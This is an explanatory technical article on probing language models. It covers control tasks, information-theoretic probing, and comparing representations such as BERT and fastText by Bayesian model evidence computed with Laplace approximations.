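# Probing as quantifying inductive bias: comparing representations by Bayesian model evidence

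## Why the choice of probe decides what probing finds

Probing is a way to find out what a language model's internal vectors encode. A researcher takes vectors from a trained model, pairs them with labels for some property of the text, such as part of speech or verb tense, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. If the classifier predicts the labels well on new text, the researcher concludes that the vectors encode the property.

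The classifier also affects what probing finds, so two researchers who probe the same vectors with different classifiers can get different results. Researchers have argued for years over which classifier to use. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the classifier by a Bayesian score and using the same score to compare one model's vectors with another's.

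### Predicting part of speech from BERT

A *representation* is a function that turns a word or a text into a vector. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version gives each word in a sentence a vector of 768 numbers that depend on the rest of the sentence. Another representation, the older fastText, gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT's vectors might therefore distinguish the noun "love" in "love is blind" from the verb in "they love jazz", which fastText's vectors cannot do.

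To check, a researcher runs a corpus through BERT, one in which linguists have already tagged every word, and stores the vector for each word. BERT's own weights stay fixed from here on. The researcher then trains a classifier, the *probe*, to predict each tag from its vector. A *linear probe* computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per tag and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

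Here $h$ is the vector and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A *neural probe*, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the output, for instance $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative values to zero. With the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English news text, a linear probe on BERT has about 35,000 weights, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 813,000. In an MLP, unlike in a linear probe, the effect of one feature can also depend on another.

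Suppose the probe gets 97% of tags right. This is weaker evidence about BERT than it seems, because most English words nearly always carry the same tag. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag gets about 90% on the Penn Treebank without a language model. The score therefore needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a representation that has learned nothing.

### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

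Zhang and Bowman (2018) ran that comparison in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before BERT, on language modelling, translation and two other objectives. They also kept one LSTM with its initial random weights. On top of each, they trained an MLP probe to predict part of speech, using all of the labelled sentences, then a tenth, then a hundredth.

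| Share of labels used | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When probes were trained on all the labels, an untrained LSTM scored within about three points of the best trained network. With 1% of the labels, it fell twenty points behind and scored below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. Random weights scramble the input but do not erase it, so a probe with enough labels can identify the words and learn which tags go with them. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a word's vector, and the untrained LSTM beat every trained model.

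Probing studies use "random" to describe several different baselines. One is an untrained network, whose output still depends on its input. Other studies draw one random vector per word, which preserves word identity exactly. Immer and colleagues draw a new random vector for every data point, so no information about the input remains. A result against one of these baselines is therefore weak evidence about how a representation would compare with the others.

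Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the representation and randomised the labels instead. Their *control task* for part of speech works like this. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Love" might become a preposition everywhere. Then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the only way to get them right is to recognise the word and remember its tag. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

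$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, an LSTM-based forerunner of BERT. On its first layer they found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

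The first two probes have indistinguishable accuracy on the real task. On the control task, the larger one learned nearly all of an arbitrary mapping from words to labels, so its 97.3 on the real task could come largely from memorization. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The choice of score also changes which representation ranks highest. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6), which is only slightly above an untrained network (96.3). By selectivity, the second layer ranks first with 31.4, followed by the first layer with 26.0 and the untrained network with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes rely on this information.

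### The dispute over simple and complex probes

One response is to keep probes simple. If a representation preserves the whole sentence, a big enough probe with enough labels can learn any labelling of it, so success shows only that the probe is capable. A linear probe has little capacity to work the task out for itself, so whatever it finds must already be in the vectors in usable form, though its 71.2 on the control task suggests that it still has some capacity to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang also noticed that in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had tagged it as singular. They guessed that the MLP had found separate signs of plurality and proper-noun status and combined them itself, which would make its output a poor guide to what ELMo represents.

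Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. If probing asks how much information a vector $R$ carries about a tag $T$, they argued, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between them:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before one sees the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected loss on new text, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vectors carry about the tag, and better probes give tighter bounds. For English part of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits. A restricted probe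 that left 0.5 would lower the bound to 3.11, and the 0.27-bit difference would be due to the probe. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

Linear probes seem to miss some properties. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent, an MLP reached 92.3% and the nearest equivalent of a linear probe 89.0%, though the MLP scored slightly higher on the control labels than on the real ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a cleaner case. On a task about agreement between words, a nonlinear but still very small probe, which multiplies two weighted sums together, beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

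Pimentel and colleagues noted an awkward consequence of their information argument, however. BERT almost certainly never gives two words in context exactly the same vector, so in principle one can recover the sentence from the vectors. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a property of English without revealing anything about BERT.

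Their results did not match this. In six of eleven languages, fastText did as well as BERT or better. In Turkish, it left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with BERT's 0.36. FastText's advantage cannot come from extra information, because a BERT vector determines the word, which in turn determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to finite training data, which means the probes were partly measuring how easy the information is to learn. They called for a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction" but did not offer one.

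They also objected to control tasks. A lookup table with no trained weights can solve a control task perfectly for every word it has seen, so preferring high selectivity means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later found a case where selectivity misleads. It replaced the classifier with a prompt to the model and got 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. This made prompting the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested otherwise. Randomising the labels does not guarantee that only the probe can learn them.

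Neither simplicity nor accuracy works as the sole criterion for choosing a probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that if only simplicity counts, giving each word its own arbitrary code beats BERT at part-of-speech tagging, because a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity. If only accuracy counts, probing becomes ordinary tagger building. They recommended plotting accuracy against complexity and reporting the whole curve. They also argued that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test, since their lookup table scored 86% on it in English, which leaves BERT little room to do better. Full dependency parsing, which recovers a sentence's whole grammatical tree, separated BERT clearly from fastText.

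Researchers still disagree about how to choose a probe. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a control task to reject six apparent successes on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In these cases, an MLP probe had scored above 0.82 by exploiting label frequencies. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) presents both positions and treats the choice as model selection, which means trying both kinds of probe and seeing which generalises.

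### From information to inductive bias

Immer and colleagues also treat probing as model selection, but with a different criterion. They start from three problems. First, probing has not been a reliable way to choose between representations, since random ones can score close to trained ones. Second, there is no agreed rule for choosing the probe. Third, it is hard to choose the task, because easy tasks show little difference between representations, while hard ones resemble ordinary language engineering, and the boundary between probing and engineering is unclear.

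*Probing as quantifying inductive bias* avoids this problem by asking how much a representation helps a model learn a task from limited data, rather than how much it encodes about the task. Such help is usually called *inductive bias*, which means whatever inclines a learner towards one solution when the data would allow many. Zhang and Bowman's table shows why the change matters. The untrained LSTM looks nearly as good as the language model when the probe is given every label, but with 1% of the labels it is worse than having no network at all, even though the vectors and the information in them are the same.

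Immer and colleagues measure this by computing the *model evidence* rather than by shrinking the training set. The model evidence is the probability that a model gives to the observed labels, averaged over its possible weights instead of computed only at the best ones. They compute it for each pairing of a representation with a *probe family*, which is an architecture together with a prior (a distribution over the weights, fixed before seeing any labels). Each representation is then scored by the highest evidence it reaches with any family on the list. This addresses the first problem by comparing every representation at its own best probe. It addresses the second because linear and neural probes are compared on the same data, so nobody has to choose between them beforehand. As for the third, asking whether a representation helps is as sensible for parsing as for part of speech, so the distinction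 between probing tasks and real ones no longer matters much.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already connected probing with inductive bias in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain why BERT, once fine-tuned on a task, often relies on shallow cues even though probes find rich grammatical information in it. They built 20 small datasets of English sentences for a model to judge as grammatical or not. In each, a target feature determined the answer, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a spurious feature usually accompanied it, such as whether the noun before the verb is singular. They then varied the share of counterexamples from zero to half the data and recorded how many a model needed before it judged almost perfectly.

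The model needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained model. Lovering and colleagues measured ease of extraction by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. They concluded that probing classifiers can be viewed as measures of a representation's inductive biases, but said they had not shown the relationship to be causal.

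Both papers use the term "inductive bias", but their methods differ. Lovering and colleagues compare two features inside one model and predict which one the model will use after fine-tuning, when all its weights are free to change. Immer and colleagues hold each representation fixed and compare it with other representations on a single task, without a competing feature. They also search over probe families, a choice that Lovering and colleagues did not address in their earlier work. Lovering and colleagues report an observed correlation, which more experiments could weaken, whereas Immer and colleagues define the inductive bias of a representation for a task as its highest evidence. We cannot tell from this definition whether a representation with high evidence also leads a fine-tuned model to rely on the right features.

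## Computing the evidence for a representation and a probe family

To compare representations by their highest evidence, a researcher needs one labelled data set, each representation's vectors, and a list of candidate probe families.

1. Fix the labelled examples. Every representation gets the same texts and the same labels. Immer and colleagues drop any label with fewer than 20 examples.
2. Run each representation over the texts once and store one vector per example.
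3. List the candidate probe families. The list should run from very simple probes to complex ones, so that no representation scores badly for want of a suitable probe.
4. For each family, write down a prior over the weights and a likelihood, which is the probability of the labels under any given setting of the weights.
5. For each pairing of a representation with a family, average the likelihood over the prior. This average is the evidence.
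6. Keep the highest evidence that each representation reaches, and compare these maxima.

In symbols, let $h_n = R(\tau_n)$ be the vector that representation $R$ assigns to text $\tau_n$, $y_n$ the label and $\theta$ the probe's weights. The likelihood is a product over examples, $p(y \mid h, \theta) = \prod_n p(y_n \mid h_n, \theta)$, where each factor is the softmax probability of the correct label. For a probe family $P$ with prior $p(\theta \mid P)$, the evidence is

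$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

and the inductive bias of $R$ for the task is the maximum over the list $\mathcal{P}$ of families:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; p(y \mid R(\tau), P)$$

Immer and colleagues write the evidence as an integral over the probe's outputs instead of its weights. For a neural probe this gives the same value, and the definition then also covers probes that have no weights, such as Gaussian processes. The calculation uses only training labels, but they also held out test data to check the scores.

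People usually report the log evidence divided by the number of examples $N$. If two pairings of representation and probe family were equally plausible before seeing the labels, the odds between them afterwards are $\exp(N \times \text{difference})$, where the difference is between their reported values. A small difference can therefore mean very long odds on a large data set.

### Why simple and flexible models can both score badly

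For a fixed set of inputs, the evidence is a probability distribution over all possible labellings, so the probabilities sum to one. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, uses this to explain why the evidence favours models of intermediate complexity. A very simple model puts its probability on a few kinds of labelling, so its evidence is low if the real labels look different. A very flexible model spreads its probability over almost all labellings, so each one gets only a small share.

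MacKay also splits the evidence into two factors:

$$\text{evidence} \approx \text{best-fit likelihood} \times \text{Occam factor}$$

For a single weight with a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the range still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range the prior allowed. If the prior allowed a range of width 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 1/100. A weight that the data leave undetermined has a factor near 1 and adds almost no penalty, so the number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to its penalty.

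### Eight labels and one feature

The integral can be computed exactly in a small case. Suppose there are eight examples, four of each class, and the representation is a single feature with two values, each shared by four examples. Probe A ignores the feature and has one unknown rate $\theta$, the probability of class 1. Probe B has a separate rate for each feature value. All rates have uniform priors between 0 and 1.

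The calculation needs only one integral:

$$\int_0^1 \theta^a (1-\theta)^b \, d\theta = \frac{a!\, b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

Probe A's evidence depends only on the label counts, four for each class, so it is $4!\,4!/9! = 1/630$ for any feature. Probe B's evidence is the product of two such integrals, one per feature value. If the feature matches the label, each group of four contains a single class and contributes 1/5, so the evidence is 1/25. If each group contains two labels of each class, it contributes 1/30, so the evidence is 1/900.

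| Feature | Probe | Best-fit likelihood | Occam factor | Evidence | Log evidence per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the label | A | 1/256 | 0.41 | 1/630 | −0.81 |
| Matches the label | B | 1 | 0.04 | 1/25 | −0.40 |
| Unrelated to the label | A | 1/256 | 0.41 | 1/630 | −0.81 |
| Unrelated to the label | B | 1/256 | 0.28 | 1/900 | −0.85 |

Probe B can never fit worse than A, since its two rates can always be set equal. With the unrelated feature, it fits as well as A but has lower evidence because its prior is spread over a second rate that doesn't improve the fit. If we treat the two features as representations, their inductive biases are −0.40 (with probe B) and −0.81 (with probe A).

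When the feature matches the label, the data favour B by about 25 to 1, but when it is unrelated to the label, they favour A by only 1.4 to 1. Eight labels can therefore provide fairly clear evidence that a feature helps, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Evidence as a running score of predictions

One can get the same numbers without an integral, by predicting the labels one at a time. Under a uniform prior, if $k$ of the first $n$ labels in a group were class 1, the probability that the next one is class 1 is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For a group of four labels that all turn out to be class 1, the successive predictions multiply to

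$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

which is the group's evidence. The order of the labels makes no difference. For a mixed group, the order 1, 1, 0, 0 gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac25 = \tfrac1{30}$, and 1, 0, 1, 0 gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac25 = \tfrac1{30}$. The same holds for any model whose examples are independent given the weights:

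$$\log p(y \mid h, P) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, h, P)$$

The evidence needs no test set because the model predicts each label before learning from it. MacKay points out that leave-one-out cross-validation measures only the last term of this sum, the prediction of one label from the other $N-1$. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log evidence equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores over every possible size of held-out set, from one example to all of them.

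The evidence measures how well a probe predicts at every stage of learning, from no labels to nearly all of them. It therefore reflects weaknesses that accuracy after full training misses, like that of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which showed only when labels were few. A badly chosen prior also lowers the evidence, mostly through the predictions made from few labels.

### Laplace's method for neural probes

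The integral has a closed form for linear regression, which a score called LogME uses, but not for a softmax probe. Immer and colleagues therefore approximate it with Laplace's method. The method finds the weights $\theta^*$ that maximize the likelihood times the prior, measures the curvature of the log of that product there, and replaces the product with a Gaussian of the same height and curvature, whose integral is known.

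The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision $\delta$. Its log is $-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, which is ordinary weight decay, so choosing $\delta$ means choosing the strength of the weight decay. With $D$ weights, the estimate is, in the form given by Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*:

$$\log p(y \mid h, P) \approx \log p(y \mid h, \theta^*) - \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log\delta - \frac{1}{2}\log\lvert C + \delta I\rvert$$

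The first term is the fit, which is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. The second is the weight-decay penalty. The third comes from the normalising constant of the prior. In the last, $C$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Together, the last two terms equal

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{\delta}\right)$$

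where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $C$. Each $\lambda_i$ measures how firmly the data pin down one direction in weight space. A direction with $\lambda_i = 0$ costs nothing, and one that the data pin down far more tightly than the prior did costs about $\tfrac12 \log(\lambda_i/\delta)$. This is MacKay's ratio of widths again, with one factor per direction.

We can test Laplace's method on the eight labels. If we write each rate as log-odds, as a softmax probe does, the method gives evidence of about 1/646 for probe A. For probe B, it gives about 1/30 with the matching feature and 1/978 with the unrelated one. The exact values are 1/630, 1/25 and 1/900, so the approximation ranks the two probes correctly with either feature.

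For neural probes, the exact Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, in which case its log determinant may not exist. The matrix is also enormous. A probe that takes BERT's 768-dimensional representations as input, has one hidden layer of 100 units and predicts one of 45 tags has about 81,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 6.6 billion entries.

The *generalised Gauss-Newton* approximation deals with the negative eigenvalues:

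$$C \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$$

$J_n$ holds the derivatives of the probe's outputs for example $n$ with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. This curvature is zero for a linear probe, so the approximation is exact in that case.

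The *Kronecker-factored* approximation then reduces the size. It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, a single example's contribution is a Kronecker product (a large matrix made by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another). One factor, $A_n$, depends on the layer's input, and the other, $G_n$, on how the layer's output affects the loss. The approximation sums the two factors separately over the examples:

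$$\sum_n A_n \otimes G_n \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_n A_n\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_n G_n\Big)$$

For the probe with 100 hidden units, this leaves about 600,000 numbers to store. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) describes the step as exact for a linear model. That is true if $\Lambda_n$ is the same for every example, as in regression with constant noise. With a softmax output, $\Lambda_n$ changes with the predicted probabilities, so even a linear probe's score is approximate here.

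### Learning the weight decay during training

MacKay (1991) already proposed using the evidence to choose both a network's architecture and its weight decay. His procedure trains the network, adjusts the weight decay to raise the evidence, retrains from scratch, and repeats until neither changes. This is too slow for large networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, do both jobs in a single training run:

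1. Start each layer with a weight decay of 1.
2. Train the weights for one epoch on the usual loss, with the current weight decay.
3. Every $F$ epochs, after an optional burn-in period, compute the Kronecker factors at the current weights.
4. Hold the weights still and take $K$ gradient steps on the weight decays to raise the Laplace estimate.
5. Return to the second step until training ends, then record the estimate.

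Once the eigenvalues $q_i$ and $w_j$ of a layer's two factors are known, the layer's determinant is $\prod_{ij}(q_i w_j + \delta)$. Changing $\delta$ therefore requires no new pass over the data, and many steps take little more computation than one. In one image-classification test, the procedure roughly doubled the training time. The gradient steps handle only continuous choices, so choosing between architectures requires running the algorithm for each and comparing the final estimates.

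Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero shows where the algorithm should stop:

$$\delta \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \delta}$$

Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the right-hand side, and MacKay calls the total the effective number of parameters. When every layer has its own weight decay, the equation applies to each layer separately.

Laplace's method assumes that the weights are at a peak of the posterior, but they aren't during training. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023) showed in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* that the algorithm then optimises a lower bound on the evidence of a simpler model, the network with its outputs linearised around the current weights. When the weights and weight decay both converge, the bound is tight and equals the Laplace estimate.

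For their probing study, Immer and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Architectures | Linear, and MLPs with 1 or 2 hidden layers of 100 tanh units |
| Weight decay | Learned, one value per layer |
| Weight training | Adam, learning rate 0.1, batches of 512, 500 epochs |
| Weight-decay updates | 100 steps of size 0.1 after every epoch |
| Hessian | Gauss-Newton, Kronecker-factored |
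| Software | laplace-torch |

In one further experiment, *Probing as quantifying inductive bias* gave each weight of a linear probe its own decay, which can switch off individual weights, and used a diagonal Hessian. *laplax* (2025) describes a similar library for JAX instead of PyTorch.

Using tanh has the side benefit of preventing a rescaling that is possible in ReLU networks, where multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Pal and Rai show that this rescaling changes the Laplace estimate, so two ReLU probes that behave identically can get different scores.

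### Practical mistakes and their signs

The easiest mistake is to fix the weight decay by hand. Many probing scripts leave it at zero, so the evidence can't be computed because $\tfrac{D}{2}\log\delta$ goes to minus infinity. A small positive value, which means a wide prior, is not much safer. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the line beat the constant (log evidence of −156.26 to −158.82). With a variance of 10,000, the constant won (−158.82 to −160.81). The probe's accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem, since a wide prior can leave the fitted weights almost unchanged. Better signs are a ranking that flips when the weight decay changes tenfold, or a layer where the two sides of the stopping equation differ greatly.

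Scores from different sets of labelled examples are not comparable either, even as averages per example. A feature that matches a two-class label perfectly scores −0.40 with 8 labelled examples and −0.05 with 200, because the poor early predictions weigh less in a longer average. The sets can differ without anyone noticing, for example if one representation has no vector for rare words and the script drops those rows. The number of examples and the count of each label should be identical in every run.

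Scores should also be compared only under the same Hessian approximation. On images of clothing, Immer, Bauer and colleagues found that a convolutional network beat an MLP under both a Kronecker-factored approximation (−0.401 against −0.468) and a diagonal one (−0.570 against −0.756). Comparing the MLP's Kronecker-factored score with the convolutional network's diagonal score would reverse the ranking. *Damping*, a common shortcut that adds the square root of the weight decay to each Kronecker factor, distorts the score even more. It lowered a convolutional network's score on a ten-class image task from −0.967 to −4.232, although the network still classified 76% of test images correctly.

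That last number is too low to be correct. Extremely strong weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero, so the probe gives every label the same probability and scores minus the log of the number of labels. This is −2.30 for ten classes and −3.81 for 45 tags. The best score over all weight decay strengths can't be lower than this, so a lower score means that the estimate is wrong or that the search for the weight decay has failed.

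A candidate list can also be too narrow. If the eight-label comparison had included only probe A, the helpful feature and the useless one would have tied at −0.81. Even the list of A and B omits a probe that always predicts 50%. With no rate to learn, that probe scores 1/256, or −0.69 per example, and beats both A and B on the useless feature. The usual sign of a list that is too narrow is a winner at its edge. If the two-layer probe wins for some representation, it is worth trying three layers or more hidden units before comparing that representation with others.

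Finally, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that the estimate deteriorates severely when training has not reached a minimum of the loss. Their remedy is to linearise the probe around the trained weights, find the best weights of that linear model, and use those in the weight-decay penalty. They also advise a separate weight decay for each group of normalised weights, which matters if the probe uses batch or layer normalisation.

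Lin and colleagues check for convergence by comparing the trained weights with the best weights of the linearised model, since the two should nearly coincide. Restarting from several initial weight decays is a check that takes less computation. In a small regression test by Immer, Bauer and colleagues, three very different starting values led to the same optimum, which a grid search also found. Immer, Bauer and colleagues also suggest keeping whichever model had the highest evidence during training. This seems risky for scoring a probe, because Lin and colleagues saw the estimate peak very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point. The reported value should come from the end of a converged run.

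## What the 28-task study found and how far to trust its scores

Immer and colleagues applied this procedure to 28 tasks, using models common around 2022. Four of the tasks use English sentences, and the rest use single words or pairs of words in six languages, including German and Turkish. For single words, the probe predicts part of speech, tense, number or case. For pairs, it predicts a label such as "subject" or "object" for the dependency arc, the grammatical link between a word and its parent.

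The sentence tasks come from standard benchmarks of language understanding. In MultiNLI, the probe decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is similar but has only two labels. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In CommitmentBank, the probe decides whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause inside a longer sentence. MultiNLI has almost 400,000 training examples and CommitmentBank has 250.

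The main models compared on the word and arc tasks were fastText and multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on about a hundred languages. The pre-trained models tested on the sentence tasks included T5. The baselines were random vectors, drawn anew for each data point, and vectors that encode only the word's identity. The study kept all the pre-trained models frozen, so its results are weak evidence about fine-tuned models and even weaker evidence about the much larger models released since.

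For random vectors, the linear probe had the highest evidence. This is expected, because there is nothing to learn except how common each label is, and hidden layers only spread the prior over more functions that predict badly. On the word and arc tasks, pre-trained vectors usually did best with one or two hidden layers. The study would therefore have underrated the pre-trained vectors if it had used only linear probes, or the random baseline if it had used only MLPs.

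T5 scored highest on the sentence tasks. But on BoolQ and RTE, the linear probe scored highest for every representation, including the random one, which suggests that frozen vectors add little on these two tasks. RTE's two labels are about equally common, so random vectors can score at best about −0.69 per example, and a pre-trained representation helps only to the extent that it scores above that.

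### Where fastText beat BERT

FastText had a higher inductive bias than multilingual BERT for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish. BERT scored higher on arc labelling, which makes sense because an arc label depends on how two words relate in a particular sentence, and fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

Immer and colleagues attribute fastText's wins to how each model handles parts of words. FastText builds a word's vector from the short character sequences inside it, so a suffix that marks tense contributes directly. This should help most in Turkish, where a word can have many suffixes. BERT's tokeniser splits a word into pieces, each with its own vector, and averaging these into one word vector can dilute the piece that marks tense.

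*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports a similar result and offers a related explanation. FastText beat BERT's layers 0 and 1 at predicting a word's semantic class, perhaps because BERT has to compose the word's meaning from pieces. FastText also composes words from pieces, but its training optimises the combined vector, while nothing in BERT's training prepares its pieces for averaging. That difference is a more likely reason for BERT's weaker performance at those layers. The same study found that BERT's performance rose steadily with higher layers, so its ranking against fastText can depend on the layer used, and it is safer to treat each layer as a separate representation.

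Multilingual BERT also shares its weights and vocabulary across all its languages, while fastText has a separate model for each. The Turkish results may therefore reflect multilingual training more than BERT's design.

### Whether longer vectors are at a disadvantage

Multilingual BERT's vectors have 768 entries and standard fastText vectors have 300, so a linear probe on BERT has more than twice as many weights. Could this difference in size alone explain fastText's wins?

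A longer vector doesn't by itself lower the evidence if the weight decay is learned. Suppose we copy every entry of a vector $k$ times and multiply the weight decay by $k$. The sum of the weights on an entry's $k$ copies then has the same prior as the original weight, so the probe makes the same predictions with the same probabilities, and its evidence doesn't change.

Entries unrelated to the label do reduce the log evidence, because the whole layer shares one weight decay. A weight decay weak enough to let the useful weights grow also lets the useless ones vary, and each of those adds a penalty. Suppose the data constrain a useless weight enough to give $\lambda/\delta = 10$. By the formula in the previous section, its penalty is $\tfrac12 \log 11$, or about 1.2. If each of BERT's 468 extra entries had one such weight, the penalties would total 561. On a data set of 10,000 examples, that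 is 0.056 per example, which could reverse a close comparison.

When Immer and colleagues gave each weight in the linear probe its own weight decay, many of the weights went to zero, so the probe could work with only part of the vector. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found a compatible result by forcing probes on ELMo and BERT to work through a bottleneck of $d$ dimensions and looking for the smallest $d$ that still gave nearly full accuracy. Real tasks generally needed fewer dimensions than control tasks with arbitrary labels, and in BERT the information was spread over more dimensions in deeper layers. However, a bottleneck can pick out any direction in the vector space, while a separate decay for each weight can only switch off individual entries. If the information about tense lies along a direction that mixes hundreds of entries, weight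 decay can't isolate it.

To test whether fastText leads on tense because BERT's vectors are longer, one could append 468 random entries, on the same scale as the real ones, to every fastText vector and recompute the evidence. If fastText still led, vector length would be an unlikely explanation. BERT's wins on arc labelling don't need this check, since any penalty for length would have worked against BERT.

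### Overfitting with a linear probe

Linear probes can overfit, though researchers often choose them because they seem too simple to do so. Immer and colleagues tested this on German part-of-speech tagging by varying the weight decay. With too little weight decay, the linear probe fitted the training labels more closely but predicted held-out labels worse.

This is unsurprising given the dimensions of the vectors. A linear probe on 768 random numbers per example can fit any labelling of up to 769 examples. CommitmentBank has 250 training examples, so without weight decay a linear probe could label all of them correctly from noise. A paper that describes a probe as linear without reporting its weight decay therefore leaves out a large part of what determines the probe's complexity. The probe's ability to fit noise also weakens the argument that whatever a linear probe finds must already be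 in the vectors.

### Whether the evidence predicts performance on new data

All of these rankings depend on the evidence being a good score. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it is often a poor guide to how well a trained model will generalise. The evidence averages over the prior, whereas generalisation depends on the weights that remain plausible after training. A model with a very wide prior can have low evidence and still predict well if a few examples rule out its bad settings.

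One of their examples used 100 noisy points generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, using the same prior for every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, yet the three-frequency model had the higher log evidence, 53.8 to 28.9. After about 50 points, the larger model was better at predicting the next one, but its poor early predictions kept its total log evidence lower until there were 297 points.

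This happened largely because the prior allowed every coefficient the same range, although high frequencies had small coefficients in the process that generated the data. When Lotfi and colleagues narrowed the prior for high frequencies to match, the nine-frequency model did well with both few data points and many.

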